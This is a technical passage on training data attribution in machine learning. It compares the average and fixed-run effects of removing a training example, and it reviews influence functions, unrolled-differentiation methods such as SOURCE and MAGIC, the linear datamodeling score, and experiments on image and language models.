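A new random seed can change a network more than removing one example does, so "the effect of removing this example" has at least two meanings. The average effect is the mean change over many random runs. The fixed-run effect is the change in one run when every random choice stays the same. An example can have a large effect in every run but almost none on average, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a score that predicts one effect well may predict the other badly.

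### Why two runs differ

A new seed changes the initial weights and the batch order, which can lead training to a different minimum. But even two runs that share both can diverge, because a rounded sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100 million + 1 − 100 million gives 0, while 100 million − 100 million + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and unless the program forces a fixed order, that order may change between runs. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow wherever the loss curves downwards.

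Experimenters can reduce the noise by pairing runs, so that the run with the example and the run without it share their initial weights and batch order. Suppose the loss on a test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the losses of paired runs have a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.02.

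Now suppose that removing a certain example raises the loss by 0.001 on average. One pair of runs shows the right sign about 52% of the time, assuming normally distributed differences. The average over $n$ pairs has a standard error of $0.02/\sqrt{n}$, and to bring this down to half the effect we need

$$n = \left(\frac{0.02}{0.0005}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

pairs. That takes 3,200 training runs for one example and another 1,600 for each further example, since the runs on the full data can be reused. Without pairing, we would need 80,000 pairs.

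Noise also limits how well any score can correlate with the measured effects. If the true average effects vary between examples with a standard deviation of 0.001, a perfect score would have an expected correlation of about 0.05 when each effect is measured from one pair of training runs, 0.33 with 50 pairs and 0.89 with 1,600. A correlation near zero may therefore be due to noisy measurements rather than poor scores.

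### Measurements of the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), using training sets small enough that they could remove each image in turn. One set had 150 handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained from ten different sets of initial weights, or from one set with ten different batch orders. For most runs they kept the last five checkpoints, which gave them 50 networks trained with each image and 50 without it.

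For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average effect on the loss differed from zero. The table gives the average p-value. A small p-value means that the effect is large relative to the noise.

| Network and data | Different initial weights | Different batch orders |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network, digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional network, photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |
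| Three-layer convolutional network, digits | – | 0.370 |
| Vision transformer with small trainable adapters, digits | – | 0.786 |

Initial weights caused more noise than batch order, and larger networks were noisier. The transformer had about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network, so the number of trainable weights alone doesn't explain the transformer's higher p-value.

These p-values shouldn't be taken literally. A well-calibrated test gives an average p-value of 0.5 when there is no effect, but two of the averages are well above that. This is probably because the average effect comes from paired runs, while the variance in the test comes from all 2,500 combinations of a network trained with the image and one trained without it, most of which are unrelated runs. The p-values are useful for comparing noise between settings, but not for estimating how many seeds a paired experiment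 would need.

The scores were noisy too. With different initial weights, influence functions had average p-values of 0.352 on the digits and 0.575 on the photographs, close to those of the measured effects. The cosine between two gradients was far more stable on the digits, with an average p-value of 0.003. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this stability as overconfidence. In the setting they show in detail, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average measured effects. The methods were better at identifying which effects varied most between runs.

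They recommend testing and using scores only on combinations with little noise. Such combinations were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. However, finding them takes many retrainings, and scores that work for unusually consistent examples may not work for ordinary ones.

### Predicting a distribution of networks

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a network at random from a distribution that depends on the data. Their method, distributional training data attribution, estimates how this distribution changes when we remove an example. The average effect is the change in the distribution's mean, but the distribution's shape can change too. Suppose three runs give outputs of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 with an example and 3, 5 and 7 without it. The average effect is zero, yet the spread is twenty times larger without the example. In one of their small regression problems,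 the largest change in the mean and the largest change in the distribution came from removing different points.

To avoid retraining, they train several networks on all the data and shift each network's final weights by an estimate of how removing the example would change them. The estimate is based on the derivative of the final weights with respect to the example's weight in the training loss, taken through all the training steps. They prove that this derivative approaches the influence function during long training, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. That component depends on the path training took.

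The proof does not assume a convex loss or a single minimum. Its main conditions are:

- the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the weights and the derivative stay bounded
- training approaches local minima, not saddle points
- at these minima, the removed example's gradient has no component along flat directions
- all curvatures at the minima that aren't zero stay above some fixed positive value
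- near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough

Under these conditions, we can approximate the distribution of networks trained without the example by shifting each trained network by its own influence function. In a test with a small network that predicted concrete strength, the correlation between influence functions and the exact derivative rose to about 0.9 late in training. The component along flat directions had almost no effect on the predictions.

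The theorem concerns a derivative, though, which may not predict the effect of removing an example completely. The two-weight model from the comparison of cold and warm starts shows this. It outputs $a$ for example A and $a+b$ for example B. If we reduce the weight of B in the training loss to 0.5, or even 0.01, long training still ends at $a = b = 1$. Only complete removal leaves $b$ at its starting value of 0. The derivative of $b$ with respect to B's weight therefore approaches zero, as the influence function predicts, but removing B changes $b$ by −1.

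Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out prediction is "not broken, just noisy". They removed four examples from the concrete data, one at a time, and trained 500 networks per removal. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. The rise in correlation with the number of seeds fits their explanation. The value of 0.9 is weaker evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation beyond ±0.9 about one time in ten. They made these predictions with the exact derivative, so the experiment did not test influence functions directly.

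### Fifty removals, fifty seeds

The *LoRIF* experiment tested many more removals, using 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small to cover 50 text sequences with 50 paired seeds each. Li, Le and colleagues chose the sequences at random before computing any scores.

To reduce the noise further, they turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They also turned off a GPU mode that rounds more coarsely, and they used only deterministic algorithms so that rounding would not add noise.

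They measured the change in loss on 487 validation texts and averaged it over the seeds. They also averaged the scores over the 50 networks trained on all the data. For each validation text, they then computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects of the 50 removals.

| Method | Average Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
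| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

This is good evidence that influence scores can partly predict the average effects of single removals in a language model. Because the removed examples were chosen at random, the result isn't limited to the highest-scoring examples. But the narrow intervals reflect only the choice of validation texts. All 487 correlations use the same 50 removals and the same 50 seeds, so another set of removals could give a noticeably different average correlation.

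We also can't tell how much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 comes from poor scores. In the invented example, 50 pairs limited even a perfect score to 0.33. The limit here must be higher, but we don't know its value. We could estimate it by comparing the effects measured with half of the seeds to those measured with the other half.

### Differentiating through a fixed run

The average over seeds may be the wrong quantity to estimate if we care about one particular network. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.021 in half of all runs and lowers it by 0.019 in the other half. The average effect is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.02, as in the earlier calculation. For someone planning a new run, the 0.02 is noise. But if a finished run belongs to the first half, leaving out the example would have raised its loss by 0.021.

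Ilyas and Engstrom express the difference as a split of the average squared error. If $f$ is the output after random retraining and $\hat f$ is a prediction that doesn't depend on the seed, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce only the first term. If we fix the initial weights, batches and arithmetic, the variance is zero, and a method could in principle predict the output exactly.

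To estimate a fixed-run effect, we can differentiate the training procedure itself, which is called unrolled differentiation. A step of stochastic gradient descent with batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of size $B$ and learning rate $\eta_t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{B}_t} w_k\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)$$

Set $w_i = 1-\epsilon$ for the example we want to remove, leave the other multipliers at 1, and let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. The initial weights do not depend on the data, so $r_0 = 0$. Differentiating the step gives the recursion that Schioppa and colleagues used, here for batches:

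$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,g_{i,t}$$

where $H_t$ is the average Hessian of the batch and $g_{i,t}$ is the example's gradient at step $t$. The last term appears only when the batch contains the example. Each use of the example therefore adds a contribution, and every later step multiplies that contribution by $I - \eta_t H_t$. After the last step, $r_T$ is the estimated change in the weights.

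With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step keeps 90% of an earlier contribution, so almost nothing remains after 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.001, 99% remains after the same 100 steps. An example from early in training can therefore still have an effect in flat directions after its effect in steep directions has faded.

For a single weight with constant curvature, the recursion settled at the influence function. The same holds for a quadratic loss with many weights. Suppose we start at the minimum and use all the data at every step. If we sum the losses instead of averaging them, $H$ is the usual Hessian and the factor $1/B$ disappears. Both $H$ and the example's gradient $g_i$ are constant, and the contributions form a geometric series:

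$$r_T = \eta\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^s g_i = \big[I-(I-\eta H)^T\big]H^{-1}g_i \;\longrightarrow\; H^{-1}g_i$$

The series converges if $\eta$ times each eigenvalue of $H$ lies between 0 and 2. Starting from a different point changes the first gradients, but their contributions fade and the limit is the same.

The table shows this for the model with labels 1, 2, 3 and 10. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and we remove the 10. The last column drops the Hessian from the recursion.

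| Steps | True difference between the runs | Unrolled derivative | Derivative without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.54 | −1.44 | −1.84 |
| 5 | −2.03 | −1.64 | −3.92 |
| 20 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −13.00 |

The unrolled derivative follows the true difference much better than the version without the Hessian. But it settles at the influence function's value of −1.5 rather than the true −2, because it is still a first-order estimate.

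### What TracIn and SOURCE leave out

We can compute the recursion forwards, by updating $r_t$ during training. This needs no stored history, but it needs an extra vector as large as the network for each example we want to remove. We can also start from the gradient of one test loss and work backwards through the run. This scores all training examples at once but needs the weights from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had unrolled exactly by then had 300,000 weights.

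TracIn avoids curvature calculations by replacing $I - \eta_t H_t$ with $I$, so its estimate keeps growing, as in the last column of the table.

SOURCE, the method that Bae, Lin and colleagues introduce, keeps the curvature but doesn't follow every step. It divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate stay constant within each one. It also treats the steps as statistically independent. For a segment with $K$ steps, learning rate $\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g_i$, the contribution of example $i$ is

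$$\big(I - e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_i$$

Each later segment multiplies this contribution by its own $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, the formula multiplies the gradient by almost exactly 1 along a direction with curvature 1, as the influence function does. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, the formula multiplies the gradient by 9.95, while the influence function multiplies it by 1,000, the value the formula would reach after infinitely many steps. Adding damping of $1/(\eta K) = 0.1$ changes the influence function's multipliers to 0.91 and 9.9, so damped influence functions roughly match SOURCE with one segment. This also suggests choosing the damping based on the length of training.

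Segments are especially useful when training has several stages. With the learning rate and number of steps in this example, a second stage erases nearly all of the first stage's effect along the steep direction but keeps 99% of it along the flat one. An ordinary influence function can't separate the stages because it uses only the final weights.

The experiments ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments, which takes six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. A variant that averages the weights within each segment takes three times as much. SOURCE generally had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, EK-FAC and TRAK. For networks trained for only three epochs on data with some wrong labels, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best.

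When only one example was removed, the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply. Results were averaged over at most 100 retrainings per subset, so noise may explain much of this drop. SOURCE predicts an average over random batch orders, so an unrolling method doesn't have to predict the result of one fixed run.

### The exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the unrolled derivative exactly for one fixed run. It works backwards through the run using REPLAY, an algorithm introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves only a few checkpoints and recomputes the weights at the steps in between by repeating training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. For a run of $T$ steps, this takes about $T + T\log T$ steps of computation, and the number of saved states grows only with $\log T$.

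Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. The LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and no earlier method did better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the absolute losses well without rescaling. This shows that a first-order estimate can be very accurate in a deep network if we calculate the derivative exactly. But 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test did not measure the effect of removing a single example.

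MAGIC's scores for one test example take three to five times as much computation as training the network. That is much less than EK-FAC or TRAK takes for a single test example, but MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for each one, so 1,000 test examples would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The computation for EK-FAC and TRAK stays roughly constant as the number of test examples grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many test examples at once.

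MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary steps before the measured part of training are often enough to fix this, but the scores then don't cover the data used in those steps.

Long training from scratch is much harder. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to all 30,518 steps of an 86-million-weight run, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward, which compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$ over the whole run. About 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the gradient made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds,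 neither distinguishable from zero with 12 subsets.

MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In the larger model, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four 100-step windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. In the smaller model, a 400-step window scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause of the low score.

Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. Broader patterns, such as which kinds of text contained the most influential blocks, did carry over to the new runs.

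### When removal changes the later data

In online reinforcement learning, fixing the seed doesn't fix the data. A policy (a network that chooses actions) collects its own training data by acting, so removing one sample changes the policy and therefore the samples it collects later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, add this effect to the recursion. If $\Delta$ is the current change in the weights and $\Delta_0$ is the change at the start of the current round of data collection, a later step with a batch of $b$ samples gives

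$$\Delta \;\leftarrow\; (I-\eta H)\,\Delta \;-\; \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla\ell_x\,\big(\nabla\log P(x)^\top\Delta_0\big)$$

where $H$ is the batch's average Hessian and $P(x)$ is the probability of collecting sample $x$. The bracket is the relative change in that probability. If the removal makes a certain action 2% more likely, the gradient of that action counts 2% more in later rounds.

An estimate of a sample's effect based only on the current round of training can have the wrong sign. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some samples that steadied the craft seemed harmful at first but improved the policy in the long run.

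The following table gives the LDS for two simulated walking tasks. Liu and colleagues let the policy collect new data after each removal.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Recursion without changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Full recursion | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Following the optimisation helped, but including the changes in later data added almost nothing, and even the full recursion predicted the effects only weakly. Liu and colleagues also prove that, with small and shrinking learning rates, the relative contribution of these changes grows only slowly with the number of rounds. The experiment covered just two rounds, so it doesn't show whether the changes matter over a full training run.

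### Choosing between the two effects

Someone deciding which data to use for a new network needs the average effect, because nobody knows in advance how the next run will turn out. Payments to data owners should also be based on the average effect, since an owner's share shouldn't depend on the seed. To explain an error by a network already in use, we need the fixed-run effect. Estimating it requires the original weights, batch order and software settings, which the developer may not have kept.

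| Question | Effect to estimate | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Should we delete this example before training a new network? | Average | Influence functions or SOURCE, averaged over several networks |
| Would a new network be more consistent between runs with this example? | Change in the spread over runs | Unrolled differentiation over many seeds |
| Would this network have made this error without the example? | Fixed-run | MAGIC, if training was short and smooth |
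| Does an example from an earlier training stage still matter? | Average | SOURCE, with a segment for each stage |
| Which samples helped this policy learn? | Fixed-run, with new data collection | RL-IF |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues doubt that fixing the seed makes prediction easier, because small changes can still make training end in a different minimum. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used EK-FAC scores to choose 5,000 harmful images to remove. Using the average scores to remove the same images from all ten runs improved accuracy more than choosing different images for each seed.

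This is consistent with the results for MAGIC. EK-FAC uses only the final weights, so it can't follow the path of a particular run, and averaging also removes noise from its scores. MAGIC does follow the path, and its predictions were accurate when training was smooth and not too long.

We can also average MAGIC's scores over several seeds to estimate the average effect, but this requires repeating the calculation for each seed. The average effect matters when researchers use the scores to plan future training. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses MAGIC to guide the collection of demonstrations for robots. If single demonstrations behave like the text blocks in Lee and colleagues' experiment, their ranking in one run would poorly predict their ranking in the next, and scores for whole types of demonstration would be more reliable.

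## Do the scores hold for groups of examples and for language models?

Removing a group of examples usually has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. In the earlier noise calculation, detecting a 0.001 rise in loss from removing one example took 1,600 pairs of training runs. If we remove 100 such examples and their effects add up, the loss rises by 0.1, and one pair is enough as long as the noise stays the same. If the effects had random signs, they would partly cancel, leaving a total change of about 0.01, which would take 16 pairs. Each retrained network also provides evidence about many examples at once, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

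Researchers usually predict a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, and Nickl and colleagues also apply the MPE to whole classes. But the sum of individual effects can be far from the group's effect, even if each one is estimated exactly.

### Two identical examples

Suppose a model has a single weight and outputs its value for every input. It is trained on two identical examples with label 1. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of 0.05 times the squared weight.

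| Removed | Weight after retraining | Change | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.952 | | |
| One copy | 0.909 | −0.043 | −0.023 |
| Both copies | 0 | −0.952 | −0.045 |

Either copy alone has almost the same effect on the weight as both together, so removing one changes little. Removing both changes the weight 21 times as much as the influence function predicts. The two exact leave-one-out effects add up to only −0.087, so adding perfect scores for single removals would also underestimate the effect of removing both. The sum of single effects can also be too large, as in the earlier three-point regression.

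Repeated text is common in language-model data. Sindlinger and colleagues found many near-verbatim patent claims and government filings in their corpus, and dropping exact repeats reduced the corpus from 341 million sentences to 163 million. For a sentence with many copies, the leave-one-out effect is probably close to zero, even if the model has learned a lot from the copies together.

### Corrections to the sum

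In 2019, Koh, Liang and two coauthors found that the additive estimate could rank groups well but still be far off on the size of their effects, as Choi, Heo and colleagues recount in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026). Later logistic-regression tests by Rubinstein and Hopkins are consistent with this.

Choi and colleagues study how much the scores within a group disagree, because a total near zero may mean either that no member matters or that large opposing contributions cancel. They measure disagreement as half the variance of the members' scores. In three models, groups with more disagreement tended to have larger errors in the summed estimate. This is only an observed association, and the variance does not bound the error.

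Their correction subtracts the removed examples' curvature from the total, as a Newton step does, but searches only a few directions. It splits the group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and scales each cluster's contribution by its own factor. With a single cluster, it can only rescale the whole sum, which would be enough for the two identical examples, where a factor of 21 makes the estimate exact.

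To test this, Choi and colleagues drew 100 random groups of training examples for each model and predicted how removing each group would change the loss on 100 test examples. The table gives the median $R^2$, which equals 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a correlation, is lower when the predictions are all too large or too small by the same factor.

| Model | Data removed | One scaling factor | Two scaling factors |
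|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The uncorrected sum had a lower $R^2$ than either version in all three models, although it ranked the groups well. The predictions were compared with the PBRF, which keeps the network close to its trained weights and outputs. The high $R^2$ values therefore show that the correction handles curvature well, but not how closely its predictions would match networks retrained without the group.

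### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent comparisons with retraining use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The usual calculation has five steps:

1. Compute a score for every pair of a training example and a test example.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train a new network on each.
3. For one test example, predict the change in loss for each subset by adding the scores of the training examples that the subset leaves out.
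4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured losses over all subsets.
5. Repeat this for the other test examples and average the correlations.

Suppose the estimated effects of removing A, B, C and D on a test loss are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Trained on | Left out | Predicted change | Measured loss | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | −0.1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
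| A, C | B, D | 0.1 | 0.62 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D | A, C | 0.5 | 0.58 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | A, B | 0.7 | 1.40 | 4 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.8. If it is 0.4 for a second test example, the LDS over the two is 0.6.

To see what a high LDS implies for single removals, take the most favourable case. The true effects $t_i$ add up exactly, the measurements contain no noise, and each subset includes every example independently with the same probability. If we use Pearson instead of Spearman correlation, the result for one test example with scores $\tau_i$ approaches

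$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

as the number of subsets grows. This is the cosine between the list of scores and the list of true effects, and a few large effects can dominate it. Suppose one example has an effect of 10 and fifty others have effects of 1 or −1. A method that scores the first correctly and gives all the others zero reaches $100/(10\sqrt{150}) = 0.82$, although it reveals nothing about fifty of the 51 examples.

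When the effects of removing examples are not additive, scores that are wrong for single removals can even get a higher LDS than correct ones. Suppose each subset includes each of the two identical examples from before with probability one half. Removing the first copy changes the weight by −0.043 if the second is present and by −0.909 if it is absent, which averages −0.476. The best additive prediction over random subsets therefore gives each copy a score of −0.476, eleven times its leave-one-out effect in the full dataset.

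A high LDS is good evidence that a method can predict the effect of training on a random subset of the data. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict the effect of removing one example from the full dataset, and LDS does not measure whether the scores have the right scale. A low LDS is ambiguous because noise in the retrained networks lowers it for every method.

### How the Bayesian influence function compares

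Kreer and colleagues used the LDS to compare the local BIF with EK-FAC, TRAK and the dot product of gradients. The local BIF estimates effects from covariances of losses over sampled weights. They computed each method's scores for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, then retrained the network on 100 random subsets and recorded the loss on all 10,000 test images. They varied the number of training images under study and the share of these that each subset kept, from 10% to 70%, and repeated the whole procedure with five seeds.

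The local BIF and EK-FAC had similar scores throughout, and both did better than TRAK and the dot product. EK-FAC was slightly ahead with more training images, though within the margin of error, and the local BIF was slightly ahead with fewer. TRAK was at a disadvantage because it normally averages over several networks but had only one here.

Two details of the design make the result hard to apply to leave-one-out effects. The scored network had trained for eight epochs, but the retrained ones had only one epoch after a short warm-up on 2,500 other images. The smallest subsets in the tests of the sampling settings also held only about 475 images, less than one batch of 1,024, so a network trained on one would take about one step after the warm-up. A first-order estimate should be accurate over a single step, which may partly explain why every method scored higher on smaller sets. Kreer and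 colleagues instead point out that removing a few images changes a small dataset proportionally more.

The other detail is that Kreer and colleagues define the LDS as a correlation over test images within each subset, averaged over subsets. Some test images have a high loss whatever the network trained on, so scores could get a high LDS by reflecting which test images are hard, even if they contained little information about which training images matter.

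The LDS also varied a lot between seeds, but the methods' scores rose and fell together, so the ordering of the methods is better supported than any particular value. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions miss the true effect of individual examples.

The result was different for a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, each on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. They then measured the loss on 256 other sequences.

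| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The local BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC. EK-FAC scored barely higher than the plain dot product, so using curvature added little.

### Recovering single effects from subsets

Instead of testing single scores on groups, we can try to work backwards from group effects to single ones. In *STRIDE* (2026), Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues do this with far fewer groups than examples. They use small trainable adjustments to a frozen model's internal activations to imitate what training on each subset would do. For a given test text, they record how much each adjustment changes the loss. They then look for a list of single effects $w$ that explains these changes $y$:

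$$\hat w = \arg\min_w\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Mw\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The matrix $M$ records which examples belong to which subset. The largest setting had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million training examples, so infinitely many lists of effects fit the measurements. The last term selects one in which most effects are zero. In theory, recovering $k$ influential examples out of $n$ takes a number of subsets proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, and this expression is about 617 for $k = 50$. This assumes that all the other effects are zero and that the effect of a subset is the sum of the effects of its examples.

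A sparse solution can be wrong when influence is not sparse. Suppose eight examples are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, and three subsets contain the examples whose first, second or third digit is 1. If only example 7 matters, with an effect of 4, each subset has an effect of 4. If all eight examples have an effect of 1, each subset also has an effect of 4, because it contains four examples. The sparse solution assigns 4 to example 7 and 0 to the others in both cases, so in the second case it is wrong for all eight.

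Dagli and colleagues report that influence is concentrated on a small fraction of the training examples in several datasets. They also note that their solutions were highly sparse, but this is weak evidence because the penalty favours sparse solutions. Large cross-effects were rare in Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet results, which fits the sparsity assumption, but many small effects could still add up to a large one.

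The subset effects are also simulated. The adjustments are trained to improve predictions on a subset, which is closer to training on the subset again than to leaving it out. Another term in the training objective penalises non-additive responses, so additive responses from the adjustments are not evidence that real removals are additive.

*STRIDE* had a small lead on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. Its LDS was 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for the gradient method LoGRA and 0.14 to 0.16 for AirRep, which learns to compare texts and was feasible to run on only three of the models. *STRIDE* was also faster than LoGRA, taking 9.9 hours on the largest model compared with an estimated 52. However, even an LDS of 0.18 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

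### A controlled test on language models

The November 2026 study by Sindlinger and colleagues removed a whole property from the training data and asked whether the scores could find the sentences that carried it. They used four grammatical patterns:

- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"
- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"
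- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars"
- **Word order in questions:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

For each pattern, they trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that matched the pattern. They repeated this with 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest models had 356 million weights and the others had 125 million. A model passed a sentence pair if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

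They kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these pairs, they ranked a sample of five million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. They compared three approximations, each using compressed gradients scaled to unit length. GradSim ignores curvature, TrackStar estimates it from products of the compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the layer-by-layer factorisation. For the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the last three columns give the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that carried the pattern.

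| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |

K-FAC was the best approximation for all four patterns. The amount of training data made little difference to how well the scores recovered the sentences, except for reflexives, which they recovered better in models trained on less text. BM25, a search method that only matches words, found reflexive sentences 100% of the time and equalled K-FAC on questions, but did worse on the other two patterns.

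Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Some sentences counted as misses may also have been relevant, because the filter for question word order found only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample.

For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues used the 5.6-billion-token corpus and a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. For the facts that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names, as well as sentences containing only one of them, unless that name was too common.

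Removing the sentences that state the facts from the training data lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the first corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model had learned, the filtered model still got 398 right. The sentences stating those 398 facts were therefore not essential, which is a problem for any method that assumes a few examples account for each answer.

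The scores were also worse at finding sentences with both names. At most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both on the first corpus, and at most 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar doing best. Under K-FAC, about two thirds of the top Wikipedia sentences contained only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

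The main limitation is that each comparison used one seed and the two models saw their data in different orders. The filtered Wikipedia model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such cases to interference between facts, because removing "Warsaw" also removes a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Random differences between the runs could also account for some of these cases, and for some of the 261 facts that only the full model got right.

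The ranking method also needs an incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one. For reflexives and negative polarity items, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much worse. A user who wants to trace an ordinary output may not have an incorrect sentence to compare it with.

### Relevant text and the size of an effect

None of these results shows how much the model would change if we removed just one of the identified sentences. The filtering experiment measured the effect of removing them all together. If thousands of sentences teach the same pattern, each can be highly relevant and still have almost no leave-one-out effect, like either of the two identical examples.

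The scores in this study also could not estimate the size of an effect. The study scaled each gradient to unit length, which turns the score into a cosine and discards the size of the prediction error. Two sentences whose gradients point in the same direction get the same score, even if one gradient is a hundred times as long and the influence function would predict a hundred times the effect.

BM25's perfect result on reflexives shows that relevant text can be found without access to the model. Dagli and colleagues got a similar result when they planted copies of test problems in a model's fine-tuning data. AirRep found 90% of the copies for problems that the model had memorised and 94% for those it had not, so it was detecting identical text whether or not that text had changed the model's answers.

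Retrieval is still useful for finding leaked test questions. But to test a predicted effect size, researchers must remove particular examples, retrain the model and compare the measured change with a prediction in the same units. Even the *LoRIF* experiment, which removed single text sequences from a language model's training data, compared only how the predicted and measured effects ranked.

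## Can leave-one-out estimates predict the loss on unseen data?

If we had enough compute to retrain without each example, the leave-one-out loss would be an almost unbiased estimate of the held-out loss. Estimates that avoid retraining are less reliable. They have closely tracked the held-out loss for idealised wide networks and several regularised image networks, but they fall toward the training loss when a network fits its training data perfectly.

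### What the exact LOO loss estimates

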